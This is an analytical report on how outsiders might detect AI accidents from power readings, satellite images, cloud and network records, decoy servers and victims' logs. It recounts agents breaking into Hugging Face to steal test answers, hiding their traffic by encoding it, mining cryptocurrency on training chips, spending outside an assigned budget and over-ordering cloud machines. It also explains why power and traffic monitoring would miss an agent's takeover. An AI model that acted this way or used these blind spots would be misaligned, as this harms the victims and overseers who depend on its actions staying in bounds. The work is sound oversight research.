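Consider a cluster of 100,000 chips in which an agent takes over 1,000 for its own purposes. Kimpson and colleagues assume 250 watts of constant overhead per chip and up to 850 watts more when it works. At full load, and leaving out cooling, the cluster draws

100,000 × (250 + 850) W = 110 MW

If the 1,000 chips were already running at full power, the agent replaces one job with another, and the total stays at 110 MW. If its job uses a tenth less working power than the old one, the total falls by 0.085 MW, or less than 0.1%. The change is largest if the chips were idle, because the agent then adds 1,000 × 850 W = 0.85 MW and the total rises from 109.15 to 110 MW, or by 0.8%.

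Ordinary events change power use much more than the agent could. In the simulations, power above the constant overhead dips by about 30% between the busy parts of a training step. If all the chips worked on one training run without smoothing, the load would swing by about 25 MW every second, which is 30 times the largest effect the agent could have. Kimpson and colleagues also cite research on hardware faults that slow a run by tens of percent for tens of seconds to hours.

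Training runs also often stop altogether. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, almost eight a day, while Meta was training Llama 3 on up to 16,384 chips. Faulty hardware caused most of them. If interruptions rise in proportion to the number of chips, a run on 100,000 chips would stop about 47 times a day. Each stop could cut the load by up to 85 MW, a hundred times what the agent could add.

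Newer systems recover faster. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) reports that a three-month run on 9,600 chips spent 97% of its time on productive training. The remaining 3% is more than two and a half days.

Hourly averages remove the fast swings, but they still vary with interruptions and with the mix of jobs. Suppose this variation follows a bell curve with a standard deviation σ of 2.2 MW, or 2% of the load. That figure is invented, and probably kind to the observer. If a takeover raises the load by δ = 0.85 MW and the observer measures a rise of exactly that size, the likelihood ratio is

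e^(δ² / 2σ²) = e^(0.85² / (2 × 2.2²)) ≈ 1.08

Prior odds of 1 to 10,000 become about 1 to 9,300, which is still too low to justify even a phone call. If the chips were already busy and the agent's job draws the same power, δ is zero and the ratio is 1. Readings over many hours could establish that the load had risen, but any new job started by the operator's staff would also raise it.

### The response as a signal

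A developer that discovers an accident may shut down far more computing than the accident itself involved. After the July break-in, OpenAI (2026) deactivated and encrypted the internal research model behind most of the activity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a wider halt, which it attributes partly to the hacking ability of Astra, an upcoming model. The company

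- paused inference by its most advanced models in research clusters if they could run code or use tools with internet access, though it restored a restricted version fairly quickly;
- stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release;
- still had its largest planned reinforcement learning run, and many jobs involving Astra, on hold on August 18.

Nobody appears to have published outside power data that shows any of this. OpenAI has not disclosed how many chips the halt affected, where they were, or whether they stood idle. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs and tests continued. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) states that the break-in did not affect the availability of its products, so the chips that served customers presumably stayed busy. The new monitoring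 also added some load, roughly 20% of the inference computing that it covers. AI companies are usually short of chips, so other teams may have used any that became free.

Even a large pause would not have shown up in regional figures. The US Energy Information Administration's *Weekly average load in ERCOT continues near record high* (2026) reports that hot weather pushed average demand in Texas to a record 74.5 gigawatts in the week ending August 22. The average fell to 73.7 gigawatts the next week. This 800-megawatt drop is twice the whole increase that FactSet found beside the Abilene campus.

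Hourly readings from a substation next to the affected data center would be more likely to reveal an accident. If half of a 400 MW site went idle for two weeks, its load would fall by up to 200 MW, and anyone following the data could notice. But maintenance, a switch to on-site generators or the transfer of a job to another site could cause the same drop in the readings. The readings would be more useful to someone who already knew about the accident and wanted to check whether the company had paused the work it said it had. For this check, the company would also need to disclose where that work normally ran.

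## Satellite images of data centers

Satellites can photograph data centers without the owners' permission, and anyone can buy a recent, detailed image for a few hundred to a few thousand dollars. Two of the five conditions are therefore easy to meet: the signal leaves the site freely, and the sensors are already in orbit. The images show how big a data center is and often whether it is running. They are much less likely to show an accident, because most AI accidents don't physically change the building.

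### Sunlight, heat and radar

Optical satellites record reflected sunlight, so their images look like ordinary photographs, but they can't photograph a site in darkness or through cloud. Thermal satellites record infrared radiation from warm surfaces, by day or night. Radar satellites send out microwave pulses and record the echoes. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, note that radar works at night and through cloud, and is most useful while a site is under construction. Most of the optical figures in the table come from HAQAST (2026), a NASA team that promotes practical uses of satellite data.

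| Satellite | What it records | Resolution | Return to the same site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel-2 (free) | Sunlight | 10 m | Every 5 days |
| Landsat 8 and 9 (free) | Sunlight and heat | 30 m for sunlight, 100 m for heat | Every 8 days between them |
| Sentinel-1 (free) | Radar echoes | About 20 m | About every 6 days |
| Pléiades Neo and WorldView-3 (commercial) | Sunlight | About 0.3 m | On order |
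| HotSat-2 (commercial) | Heat | 3.5 m | On order |

Free satellite images are sharp enough to show a new roof but far too coarse to show a fan. Public thermal data is even coarser. A large site of 100,000 square meters fills only ten of Landsat's 100-meter thermal pixels. ECOSTRESS, an instrument on the International Space Station, has only slightly finer resolution, at 70 meters, according to NASA (2026).

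Clouds make usable thermal images less frequent than satellite return times suggest, because a thermal satellite passing over a cloud measures the temperature of the cloud top. *Fast Fourier Convolutional GAN for 30 m Clear-Sky Land Surface Temperature* (Alfouly, 2026) reports that clouds cover about 67% of the Earth's surface at any moment.

### From a roof to a number of chips

The most detailed public attempt to measure AI data centers from above is a database by the nonprofit research institute Epoch AI. Its *Methodology* describes how the database works.

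The researchers usually get a rough location from news, permits and company announcements before they search the satellite images. After reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, they looked for freshly cleared land there and found buildings that matched an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana. The combination of outdoor cooling equipment, a row of backup generators and an electrical substation distinguishes an AI data center from a warehouse.

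Free Sentinel-2 images then supply rough dates for the land clearing and the roofs. For the cooling equipment Epoch buys images with a resolution of 30 centimeters or better, identifies the type of cooling, and counts the units and the fans on each. The cooling equipment indicates how much power the site can use, since nearly all of it turns into heat. From the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, Epoch built a model that predicts a unit's capacity from its type, its floor space, and the number and size of its fans. Then

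IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

where IT power is what the computers can draw, and the overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. Dividing IT power by the power that one chip needs, including its share of the server and network, gives the number of chips. Epoch usually has to infer the type of chip from what the owner was buying at the time.

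One building at Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The model estimates their total cooling capacity at 210.5 MW. A permit lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to about 212 MW.

Few estimates are that accurate. Based on the product specifications, the true capacity could be anywhere from half to twice what the model predicts. Its results have been 77% to 118% of other reference values, but Epoch had tuned the model on those values, so a new site is a harder test. Epoch expects 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Misidentifying the equipment causes larger errors. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the researchers mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got 1.5 gigawatts (GW), which is unrealistic for a building of that size. Epoch compares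 several sources where possible. For each building of the Stargate campus in Abilene, six sources gave between 139 and 190 MW, and Epoch settled on 147 MW.

### Huawei's site at Horinger

*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) applied the method to a campus in Inner Mongolia whose owner publishes little about it. The campus has three zones of almost identical three-story buildings. Those in the northern zone have few or no cooling towers, so they are unlikely to hold powerful AI chips. That left four finished buildings with dense cooling, whose IT power the model estimated at 286 MW.

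An empty building can have cooling towers on its roof, so the researchers also looked for signs of operation. One image showed what looked like water vapor above a tower. In others, some fans had colored "ghosts" around them. A satellite records each color at a slightly different moment, so a moving fan blade appears in a different place in each color. These signs suggested that three of the four buildings were running by August 2026.

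The rest of the calculation depends on documents. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* multiplies the capacity by 76%, the reported share of racks in use in the area. This reduces 286 MW to about 217 MW, and leaving out the fourth building brings it to 170 MW. From Huawei's chip sales, Cottier and Bye infer that this power feeds about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older ones. A 910C does about 0.76 times the work of an Nvidia H100, so

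105,000 × 0.76 ≈ 80,000

and the older chips bring the total to 81,000 H100-equivalents. The 90% confidence interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000, a factor of almost four. Even the top of that range is small next to Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data center known, which had about 14 times Horinger's central estimate.

That is a lot to learn about a Chinese company's computers from the outside, but Epoch's published history of the site relies on seven high-resolution images. Building 1 was running on June 11, 2025, and the next entry, from March 5, 2026, shows vapor above its towers. If the building had shut down for the whole autumn, this record would not show it.

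### How much the database covers

When Epoch launched the database in November 2025, it covered 13 American sites with about 15% of the world's AI computing power, according to *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). It now covers 99 sites with a combined IT capacity of 15.7 GW. Epoch estimates that they account for 46% of the AI computing power in use as of December 3, 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%.

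Some of the gap is deliberate, since Epoch mostly leaves out sites that opened before 2024. Many sites under 100 MW are also missing, and together they could have a lot of computing power. Amazon's standard cloud buildings can hold tens of thousands of AI chips without any obvious fans outside, so the cooling model does not work on them.

Researchers disagree about how much satellites could find if someone searched harder. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) considers satellites reliable for sites above about 10 MW. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) is less confident and doubts that images can distinguish AI data centers from other data centers. Epoch's experience supports the less confident view, because its researchers usually need a tip from the news or a permit, even when the owner is not trying to hide the site.

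### Announcements that the images contradicted

In *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a research and policy organization, compared company statements with satellite images of two sites.

The first is a 100 MW data center that Khazna is building in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. Khazna announced on October 15, 2024 that it had broken ground, and a Sentinel-2 image from the day before supports this. On April 21, 2025 it announced that the "steel structures" were complete. However, an image from April 3 shows unfinished foundations, and what looks like the steel frame was only nearing completion in late August. FAS acknowledges that Khazna may mean something else by "steel structures". Khazna had also promised in 2024 that the site would be operating by the third quarter of 2025, but its April announcement gave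 December 2026 as the date for the first phase alone.

Elon Musk's company xAI had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines at Colossus, the older of the two data centers it built in the Memphis area, but by April 2025 there were 35. Pictures from an airplane flown over the site to take them revealed the extra turbines, though FAS argues that satellite images could have done so too. After public complaints, xAI began to remove the extra turbines. A satellite image from October 2025 shows 12, within the 15 that xAI's new permit allowed. Images also cast doubt on xAI's claim of a gigawatt at the newer site, Colossus 2, where Tom's Hardware reported about 350 MW of cooling at the time. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2 has since grown to 1,246 MW.

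In each case the evidence was large, outdoors and in place for weeks or months. FAS concludes that optical images are better for monitoring construction than daily operation, because a finished data center changes little on the outside. An image can show the fans, but not how fast they turn.

### Claims about heat

Heat should track operation more closely, and the London company SatVu sells thermal images to investors on that basis. In *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026), SatVu claims that its images can show a data center going live days or weeks before the owner announces it, and that it can monitor sites around the clock "regardless of weather". The second claim is doubtful because SatVu's satellite uses an infrared camera, and thick cloud blocks infrared.

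SatVu showcases an image of a site in Rockdale, Texas, in which working cooling units and electrical equipment stand out as hot. *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* reports that the site is a 700 MW bitcoin mine. The camera on HotSat-1, the satellite that took the image, later failed, according to Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2*. Its successor entered commercial service in June 2026. SatVu says a future fleet could revisit a site up to 20 times a day, according to DataCentreNews UK.

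There is no test in which someone outside the company compares the thermal images with a data center's metered power. The closest example is from a gas export terminal in Texas. In *Hot or Not* (2026), SatVu reports that AllSource Analysis used HotSat-2 images and other data to confirm that a production unit there was running. However, AllSource was SatVu's partner in the work, and it is easier to tell whether a gas plant is on than how hard a data center is working.

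Independent studies with coarser sensors show that a data center's warmth is easy to misinterpret. In a poster for HAQAST (2025), Friedland and Holloway used Landsat to show that a data center in Atlanta was warmer than its surroundings, but they had not yet checked whether its heat changed over time. A widely reported study led by Andrea Marinoni of the University of Cambridge found that the land around thousands of data centers was about 2°C warmer on average once they were operating, and implied that waste heat was the cause. Judge (2026) replies in *Data centers face new scrutiny over heat island effect* that concrete roofs and car parks are enough to explain the warming.

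The blogger Andy Masley does the arithmetic. The study's pixels were 500 meters on a side, or 250,000 square meters. If roofs and asphalt are 20°C warmer than grass on a sunny day, then 25,000 square meters of them raise the average for the pixel by

20°C × 25,000 / 250,000 = 2°C

even with every computer switched off. Masley admits to having no good explanation for why the warming appears so abruptly around each site's recorded opening date. Still, a warm patch on a coarse thermal map is mostly evidence that someone has built something there.

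### Which accidents would show

Take an accident that stops an entire data center for one day. Landsat's thermal sensors pass every eight days, and if a third of passes are free of cloud, the probability of a usable image on that day is

1/8 × 0.33 ≈ 0.04

So even if Landsat could always tell a stopped site from a running one, a run of normal images would lower the odds of such an accident by only about 4%. The probability of detecting a two-week stop is higher, about one half, if cloud on one pass is independent of cloud on the next. OpenAI paused some of its training for that long after the July break-in, but there is no evidence that the pause idled an entire building. A partly idle site would be weak evidence of an accident, because data centers typically draw an average of only 60% to 80% of their capacity.

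Accidents like OpenAI's, in which the chips keep working, would leave the fans and chillers as they were.

Fire is the clearest exception, because thermal satellites already watch for fires and can detect them at night and through dense smoke, as *Wildfire Propagation Modeling using Satellite-Derived Parameters and Generalized Elliptical Frames* (2025) explains. But batteries and transformers also catch fire for reasons unrelated to AI, and a satellite image of a burning roof doesn't show what started the fire.

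An explosion would be easier to detect, because a collapsed roof or debris stays visible to optical and radar satellites long afterward. A ruptured gas turbine or a bomb could cause the same damage. Some data centers have dozens of turbines beside them, so an investigator would reasonably suspect the turbines first.

If an accident shut a site down for months, several images in a row might show still fans, no vapor and cold equipment. The images might look the same if the owner were replacing the chips, had lost a tenant or was waiting for a power line. Vapor also disappears in warm, dry weather. Night-time images can show that an area has gone dark, but they are no better for identifying the cause. NASA's images of Houston from February 2021 show large areas that went dark because of a winter storm.

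A company or government that discovered something alarming might evacuate a site or put guards around it. A satellite image could show an empty car park, a new fence or a line of vehicles at the gate. Car parks also empty on holidays and when construction crews finish, and police may be there for a protest, since opposition to data centers is spreading. FAS treats vehicles as a weak sign even of normal operation. An observer would need many earlier images of the same car park at the same hour to recognize an unusual morning, and nobody has bought those images for most sites.

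It would be even harder to tell which developer had the accident. Epoch notes that when a developer rents computing from a company such as Oracle or Amazon, the arrangement for a given data center is often secret. Even a perfect image of a dark, guarded building might therefore identify only the company renting out the computing, not the developer whose model had been running inside.

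## Records of chip sellers, cloud companies and network operators

The company that rents out a data center knows which developer is renting it, which a satellite image may not show. Chip sellers know who bought the computers inside, and network operators know how much data leaves the building. All three keep these records routinely, outside the developer's control. But few of the records would look different after an accident, and hardly anyone outside these firms can read them.

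### Chip sales

Anyone who wants to train a large model needs thousands of specialized chips and has to order them months ahead. Wasil and colleagues suggest that governments search customs records for a sudden rise in imports of AI chips to a region whose known data centers don't need them. Banks could flag large purchases of these chips, as American banks already report suspicious transactions to the authorities. In the early 2010s, one bank's report led to the discovery of an international bribery scheme and the seizure of more than $100 million.

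Governments can use the records of chip sellers, cloud companies and network operators to follow a rival's AI project. But chips made and used in the same country never pass through customs, and a buyer can hide its identity by using a shell company.

Chip sellers' shipment records are useless for detecting an accident. An agent that misbehaves runs on chips the developer bought long before, so the shipment is equally likely whether or not an accident follows, and the likelihood ratio is 1. A developer with more chips may be more likely to have an accident at some point, but that affects only the prior odds.

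Wasil and colleagues also discuss chips that would report their own location or notify the authorities of unauthorized use. Location reports wouldn't reveal that an agent had taken over chips, because the chips wouldn't move. Notices of unauthorized use might help, but the technology needs more development, and permitted and unauthorized computing often look alike.

Chip sales also cannot show who is running a stolen model. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes. Eight Nvidia H200 chips, the usual number in one server, have 8 × 141 = 1,128 gigabytes of memory, just enough to hold the weights. The developer may have needed tens of thousands of chips to train the model, but a thief could run a copy on one or two servers, and customs officers would have no reason to notice a shipment that small.

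### Accounts, bills and alarms

A cloud company records who opened an account, how they pay, which machines they rent and for how long. It logs the commands that create machines or change settings, and uses security tools to check for known signs of a break-in. A small customer may need little more than an email address and a payment card to open an account, while a developer that wants thousands of AI chips negotiates a contract.

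If a model obtained computing power without permission, what the cloud company saw would depend on whose account the model used. The least visible choice is machines that the developer already rents. Large developers often reserve chips for months or years, in which case the bill would not change at all. Suppose instead that the developer paid $3 per chip per hour. An agent that took over 1,000 idle chips for a day would add

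1,000 × 24 × $3 = $72,000

to the bill. At the same price, a cluster of 100,000 chips costs $7.2 million a day, so the increase would be about 1%.

Smaller amounts would go unnoticed in these records. *RSIGym* (2026) describes an experiment in which an agent based on the model Opus 5 had a fixed budget for AI research but sent 15 requests to other models through an account outside that budget, at a cost of about six cents. The researchers found out because a second agent was monitoring the first one's actions, and they stopped the run.

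An agent can also order more machines on its user's account. InfoQ (2026) reports a case from May in which a user gave an agent full access to an Amazon Web Services (AWS) account and a deadline for scanning DN42, a hobbyist network. The agent rented five powerful machines and other services, then repeated the order several times. The user noticed a day later, when AWS charged their card $6,531.30. AWS presumably had every order in its logs, but the orders came from a real customer's account with valid credentials, as they would have if the user had wanted the machines.

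An agent that used a stranger's account would look like a thief. *The Rise of LLMJacking* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026) describes criminals who run AI models through stolen cloud accounts and leave the victims with bills for hundreds of thousands of dollars. *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI in Breached Clouds* (Ticong, 2026) reports that spies or criminals linked to China do something similar with victims' computing power. If such crimes outnumber runaway agents by a thousand to one, and both leave the same records, the odds that a given case is an accident are 1 to 1,000.

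The speed of requests can show that software sent them, but not whether the software was an AI or whether anyone had told it to attack. Elastic's *CyberStrikeAI hit AWS* covers an AI-run intrusion into four AWS accounts over 16 days, in which the logs show 56 requests within 141 milliseconds. No person could type that fast, but a simple script could send requests that quickly.

### The agent that mined cryptocurrency

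In one published case, a cloud company's alarm exposed an AI accident. *Let It Flow* (2025), by a team linked to the Chinese technology company Alibaba, describes the training of ROME, an agent for programming and similar work. Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations by the team's training servers. Some of the traffic looked like attempts to reach other machines on the internal network, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining, in which computers perform calculations to earn digital money.

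The team reasonably suspected a wrong setting or an intruder at first. Microsoft (2026) has observed attackers installing mining programs on servers that pass requests to AI models. *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes a malicious agent that recruits other agents for mining, so proof that an AI did the mining would not show that it was an accident.

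But the violations recurred at irregular times in different training runs. The team compared the firewall's timestamps with its training logs and found that the suspicious traffic always coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. The logs also showed that the agent had started the actions that caused the traffic. It had gone beyond its tasks by diverting some of the chips to mining and, in one instance, opening a connection through which an outside computer could have controlled an Alibaba machine.

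Such a match in timing can be very strong evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that these episodes took up a tenth of the running time and that five separate alerts all fell within them. An intruder who acted independently of the training would produce that match with probability 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000, while a misbehaving agent would produce it almost every time. The likelihood ratio would be about 100,000, enough to turn prior odds of 1 to 1,000 into 100 to 1. The calculation requires both the firewall's records and the training logs, and a cloud company normally has only the former. The match also can't rule out that someone had planted the idea in the agent's training tasks.

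Everyone known to have seen the alarm at the time was connected to Alibaba. *Let It Flow* does not mention any report to a regulator, to the owner of the outside computer or to anyone else. The alarm would probably have stayed just as private even if an independent developer had rented the servers, because Alibaba Cloud sends its mining alerts to the customer.

The public found out because the team described the episode in a few paragraphs on safety data in a long technical paper. According to The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say* (2026), the paper came out in December and the team revised it in January. It got wide attention only in March, when Alexander Long, the head of the AI company Pluralis, pointed to the passage on X. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) appeared on March 7. The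 OECD's *Alibaba AI Agent ROME Engages in Unauthorized Crypto Mining and Network Tunneling* (2026), an entry in an international database of AI incidents, has the same date and was apparently based on the press coverage, not the paper.

The team's account gives no date, number of chips or amount mined. It describes the events in a section on preparing training data, for which the team also used other models, so the agent may not have been ROME. Alibaba and the researchers did not immediately respond to Axios or The Block. According to a later statement on X, which readers attributed to the team, a model investigating high processor use had only simulated a miner inside an isolated sandbox, with no effect on anything outside. That is hard to reconcile with a working connection to an outside computer. The firewall's records could probably settle the question, but Alibaba has them.

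### How long it takes to move a model

A network operator can record the addresses at both ends of a connection, the time, and the amount of data. Encryption usually hides the content. The theft or escape of a model's weights should be one of the easier events to see in such records, because the files are so large. One TB is 8 trillion bits, so at 10 gigabits per second (Gbps) the transfer takes

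8,000,000,000,000 / 10,000,000,000 = 800 seconds

or about 13 minutes. At 100 megabits per second (Mbps), the speed of an ordinary home connection, it takes about 22 hours.

Whether the transfer stands out depends on how much data the site normally sends. Public figures for individual AI data centers are scarce, so the table uses invented figures for two sites. It assumes that the large site sends 500 Gbps, about what 22 of the machines in the DN42 case could send at full speed, and that the closed research cluster sends 1 Gbps. The fastest transfer in the table uses the full connection of one DN42 machine.

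| Transfer speed | Time for 1 TB | Added to the large site's traffic | Added to the research cluster's traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22.5 Gbps | 6 minutes | 4.5% | 2,250% |
| 10 Gbps | 13 minutes | 2% | 1,000% |
| 100 Mbps | 22 hours | 0.02% | 10% |
| 10 Mbps | 9 days | 0.002% | 1% |

At the large site, even the fastest transfer could look like a few minutes of heavy traffic. The research cluster's operator would have a good chance of noticing a fast transfer, but a thief could keep the increase in traffic to 1% by transferring the data slowly.

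Operators of large networks often save effort by recording only a sample of packets, the small units in which data travels. These records can still reveal a transfer of model weights. One TB of weights fills about 667 million packets of 1,500 bytes, so a router that records one packet in 10,000 would record about 67,000 of them, enough to estimate the size of the transfer to within 1%. But a short message of 20 packets has only a 0.2% chance of being recorded at all. The notes and small web requests that OpenAI's agents sent in May would mostly be missing from sampled records.

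It is harder to tell what a large file is, because developers copy weights to other data centers to serve customers, back up data and exchange datasets with partners. A large transfer would be more suspicious if it went to an address that had never received data from the site, though the first transfer to any new partner would too. If the thief rents a machine from the same cloud company, the file may never cross another operator's network.

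### What encrypted traffic gives away

Recent research has shown that an eavesdropper can learn a lot about AI conversations without breaking the encryption. A model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and many services send tokens as they appear. Encryption hides the text but adds only a constant to its length, so packet sizes reveal token lengths. If a service puts several tokens in one packet, the eavesdropper learns only their combined length, as *NetEcho* (2025) explains.

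In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether software could recognize the topic of a conversation with an AI model from its encrypted traffic. They sent 28 commercial models 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, along with up to 11,716 unrelated questions, and trained software to tell the encrypted answers apart. Then they projected the results to a network with 10,000 unrelated conversations for each one about money laundering. For 17 of the models, the software would find 5% to 20% of the money laundering conversations with no false alarms.

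The experiment was too small to establish that the software raises no false alarms. When an event doesn't occur in n trials, its true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3/n. Even if none of the 11,716 unrelated questions had set off a false alarm, the rate could be as high as 1 in 3,900. At that rate, 10,000 unrelated conversations would produce about 2.6 false alarms. If the software catches a tenth of target conversations, a single target conversation would add an average of 0.1 correct alarms, so fewer than 4% of all alarms would be correct. Some AI companies have since introduced countermeasures, though none of the three kinds that McDonald and Bar Or tested gives full protection.

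Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, tried to identify more than the topic:

- which of 10 models had written an answer, with 97.7% accuracy;
- which of six types of request it answered, with 76.7% accuracy;
- which of 10 types of task a team of agents was working on, with up to 90.7% accuracy.

Guessing would give 10%, 17% and 10%. The traffic of a single agent was enough to reveal something about the team's task.

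These results don't carry over easily to accidents. Pouryousef and colleagues recorded traffic right next to the user or the agents, assumed that the eavesdropper could tell where each interaction began and ended, and had the software choose from a list of answers it had trained on. Nobody has a large collection of traffic from AI accidents for training such software. When a developer tests its own agents, the model and the agent software can exchange messages entirely inside the developer's network. An outside operator then sees only the agents' traffic with other websites, which differs from the traffic in these studies.

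### Decoy servers

Some researchers set up decoy servers, or honeypots, instead of waiting for records from a network operator. A honeypot has deliberate weaknesses and no real users, so anyone who connects to it is at least a little suspicious.

Many visitors to decoy AI servers are harmless or routine. *OllamaDrama* (2026) ran four decoys from June 29 to September 20, 2026, and reports 290,887 interactions from 2,793 IP addresses, or about 870 interactions per decoy per day. *InferD* (2026) describes a similar decoy that ran for eight weeks from May to July. Many of its visitors sent only one request, and many belonged to well-known services that scan the whole internet.

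In *LLM Agent Honeypot*, Reworr and Volkov (2024) tried to identify the AI agents among the attackers. Their decoys contained hidden text that told any AI reading it to enter a certain command. An ordinary attack program would not understand the text, and a person would need several seconds to read it and reply, so a sensible reply within about 1.7 seconds pointed to an AI. In about three months the decoys recorded 8,130,731 hacking attempts. Eight of these, about one in a million, came from possible AI agents. At least one of the eight was probably a person who had followed the hidden instructions, since the replies often took more than 10 seconds. That was before February 2025, and agents have become far more common since.

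Hidden instructions also work less well on newer models, which developers train to ignore them. Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026), in *Say Shibboleth*, therefore built decoys that grant access in return for information, such as the name of the visitor's model or a written reason for a change. If the agent gives no usable name, software compares its writing style with samples from known models. In lab tests, this identified the right model out of 15 about 90% of the time. Other traps tested for the harness, which is the software that connects a model to its tools, and identified the right one out of four in 92% of runs. Writing style still provided useful evidence when the researchers told agents to give a false name.

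This attribution is limited. Thousands of customers may use the same public model, so its name doesn't reveal whose agent it was. An unreleased model, like the one behind most of the July break-in, would not be on the list. Some agents can also recognize the trap. Pasquini and colleagues cite a test in which a hacking agent recognized 97% of common decoys when its instructions listed the telltale signs, and 19% when they didn't.

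A decoy can catch an AI agent that has done nothing wrong. SANS ISC's *The Coding-Agent Trap* describes a decoy AI server that someone had included in an offer of "free" AI services. A real coding agent connected to it and sent its session history and details of its user's files.

The main limitation of decoys is that they record only the agents that connect to them. The *InferD* and *OllamaDrama* decoys were both online in July 2026, but OpenAI's agents were looking for something at Hugging Face and had no particular reason to connect to an unrelated server. Hugging Face's own logs were far more useful as a record of that attack.

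### Who can see the records

Researchers can publish what their decoys catch, but the other records are mostly private. Cloud contracts generally require the company to keep customers' data confidential, and many countries restrict what network operators may disclose about traffic. Operators also tend to delete detailed traffic records after a while, so someone who hears about an accident months later may find them gone.

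The firms with the best records often also invest in the developer. Microsoft has supplied computing power to OpenAI and invested in it, and Amazon and Google have done the same with Anthropic. A cloud company that reported a suspicion would risk a large customer and perhaps the value of its investment. The suspicion would usually be wrong, because most alarms have a criminal or harmless cause.

Police and courts can demand the records, but they need some reason to ask. Banks must report suspicious payments without being asked. A similar duty for cloud companies would bring more alarms to the attention of outsiders, although the reports might not identify an AI accident as the cause. Alibaba Cloud would probably have reported a hacker, since that was what its customer first suspected.

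## Break-ins at other organizations and who noticed them

When an AI agent breaks into another organization, the victim has its own record of the break-in. Unlike a cloud company, it owes the developer no confidentiality, and it was probably already watching for intruders. In 2026, agents from at least four developers got into other organizations' systems during tests. Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents entered in July, noticed within about two days but could not tell whose agents they were. At least two other victims did not know about the break-ins until the developer contacted them.

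### A weekend at Hugging Face

The agents were taking ExploitGym, the hacking test that OpenAI had resumed on July 7, and had guessed that Hugging Face might host the answers. By OpenAI's account, they first obtained internal data from a Hugging Face server at 04:38 UTC on Saturday, July 11. By early Sunday they had administrator access to several groups of servers, and they later copied four private code repositories.

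Hugging Face published its own timeline on July 27 in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). A summary, noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, puts the last action at 14:14 UTC on Monday, July 13, after the security team had cut network access. By then, the agents had been inside for almost 58 hours. The timeline covers about 17,600 actions, 44% of them on Saturday, July 11. It starts on July 9, two days before the break-in, because it includes the agents' earlier actions on other computers.

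Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company's first public statement, credits AI with the discovery. The company's security software uses a language model to separate real warnings from the daily noise, and a combination of several warnings exposed the attack. Later accounts are more critical. Anzenna, a security vendor, writes that the software combined the warnings correctly but never raised their priority, so it did not alert the staff on call. noze writes instead that nobody put the warnings together while the attack was running. In both accounts, the sensors worked but people reacted late, as with Sweden's gamma stations on April 27, 1986. As one of its fixes, Hugging Face announced that a serious alert now reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend contributed to the delay.

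Hugging Face then gave the logs to commercial AI models to work out what the agents had done, but the models' safety rules blocked much of the work because they did not distinguish investigators from attackers. The team switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that it could run on its own computers, and finished in hours what it says would usually take days. Because the agents had encoded their traffic, a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the passwords and keys they had taken. The team found the rest after working out the encoding.

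Some of the evidence was briefly public. The agents stored commands, results and stolen data in public datasets on Hugging Face, including a 16-megabyte archive of private test material that they had encrypted and split into five parts. Any visitor could have downloaded the parts, but they would have looked like meaningless files among the enormous number on the site. Nobody outside is reported to have noticed them.

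### What the victim could tell on its own

On July 16, three days after the attack ended, Hugging Face told the public that an AI agent system had carried it out from start to finish. The company did not know which model the system used. It considered two possibilities: a commercial model that someone had tricked into ignoring its safety rules, or a freely downloadable model without such rules. Both possibilities assume that someone wanted to break in. The company reported the attack to law enforcement. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach*, published on July 20, still describes the culprit as unknown.

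Hugging Face correctly identified the kind of attacker but did not suspect an accident. A criminal's agents would have left much the same logs as a developer's test that had got out of control.

The agents' targets were better clues. Their confirmed access was to five datasets with solutions to ExploitGym and a similar test, CyberGym. The agents were also rather cautious. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee, who noticed that they ran every destructive cloud command in a mode that only simulates the result.

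The choice of target was evidence of an accident, but perhaps not enough to make an accident the best guess. Suppose, with invented numbers, that nine in ten runaway test agents would go for the answers to a hacking test, but only one in a hundred criminals would. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.01 = 90. If criminal attacks outnumber runaway agents by a thousand to one, the posterior odds of an accident are 90 to 1,000, or about 1 to 11, so crime would still have been the better guess. Even an investigator who correctly guessed that it was an accident would have had several AI developers to consider, since ExploitGym is freely available.

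### The alert at OpenAI

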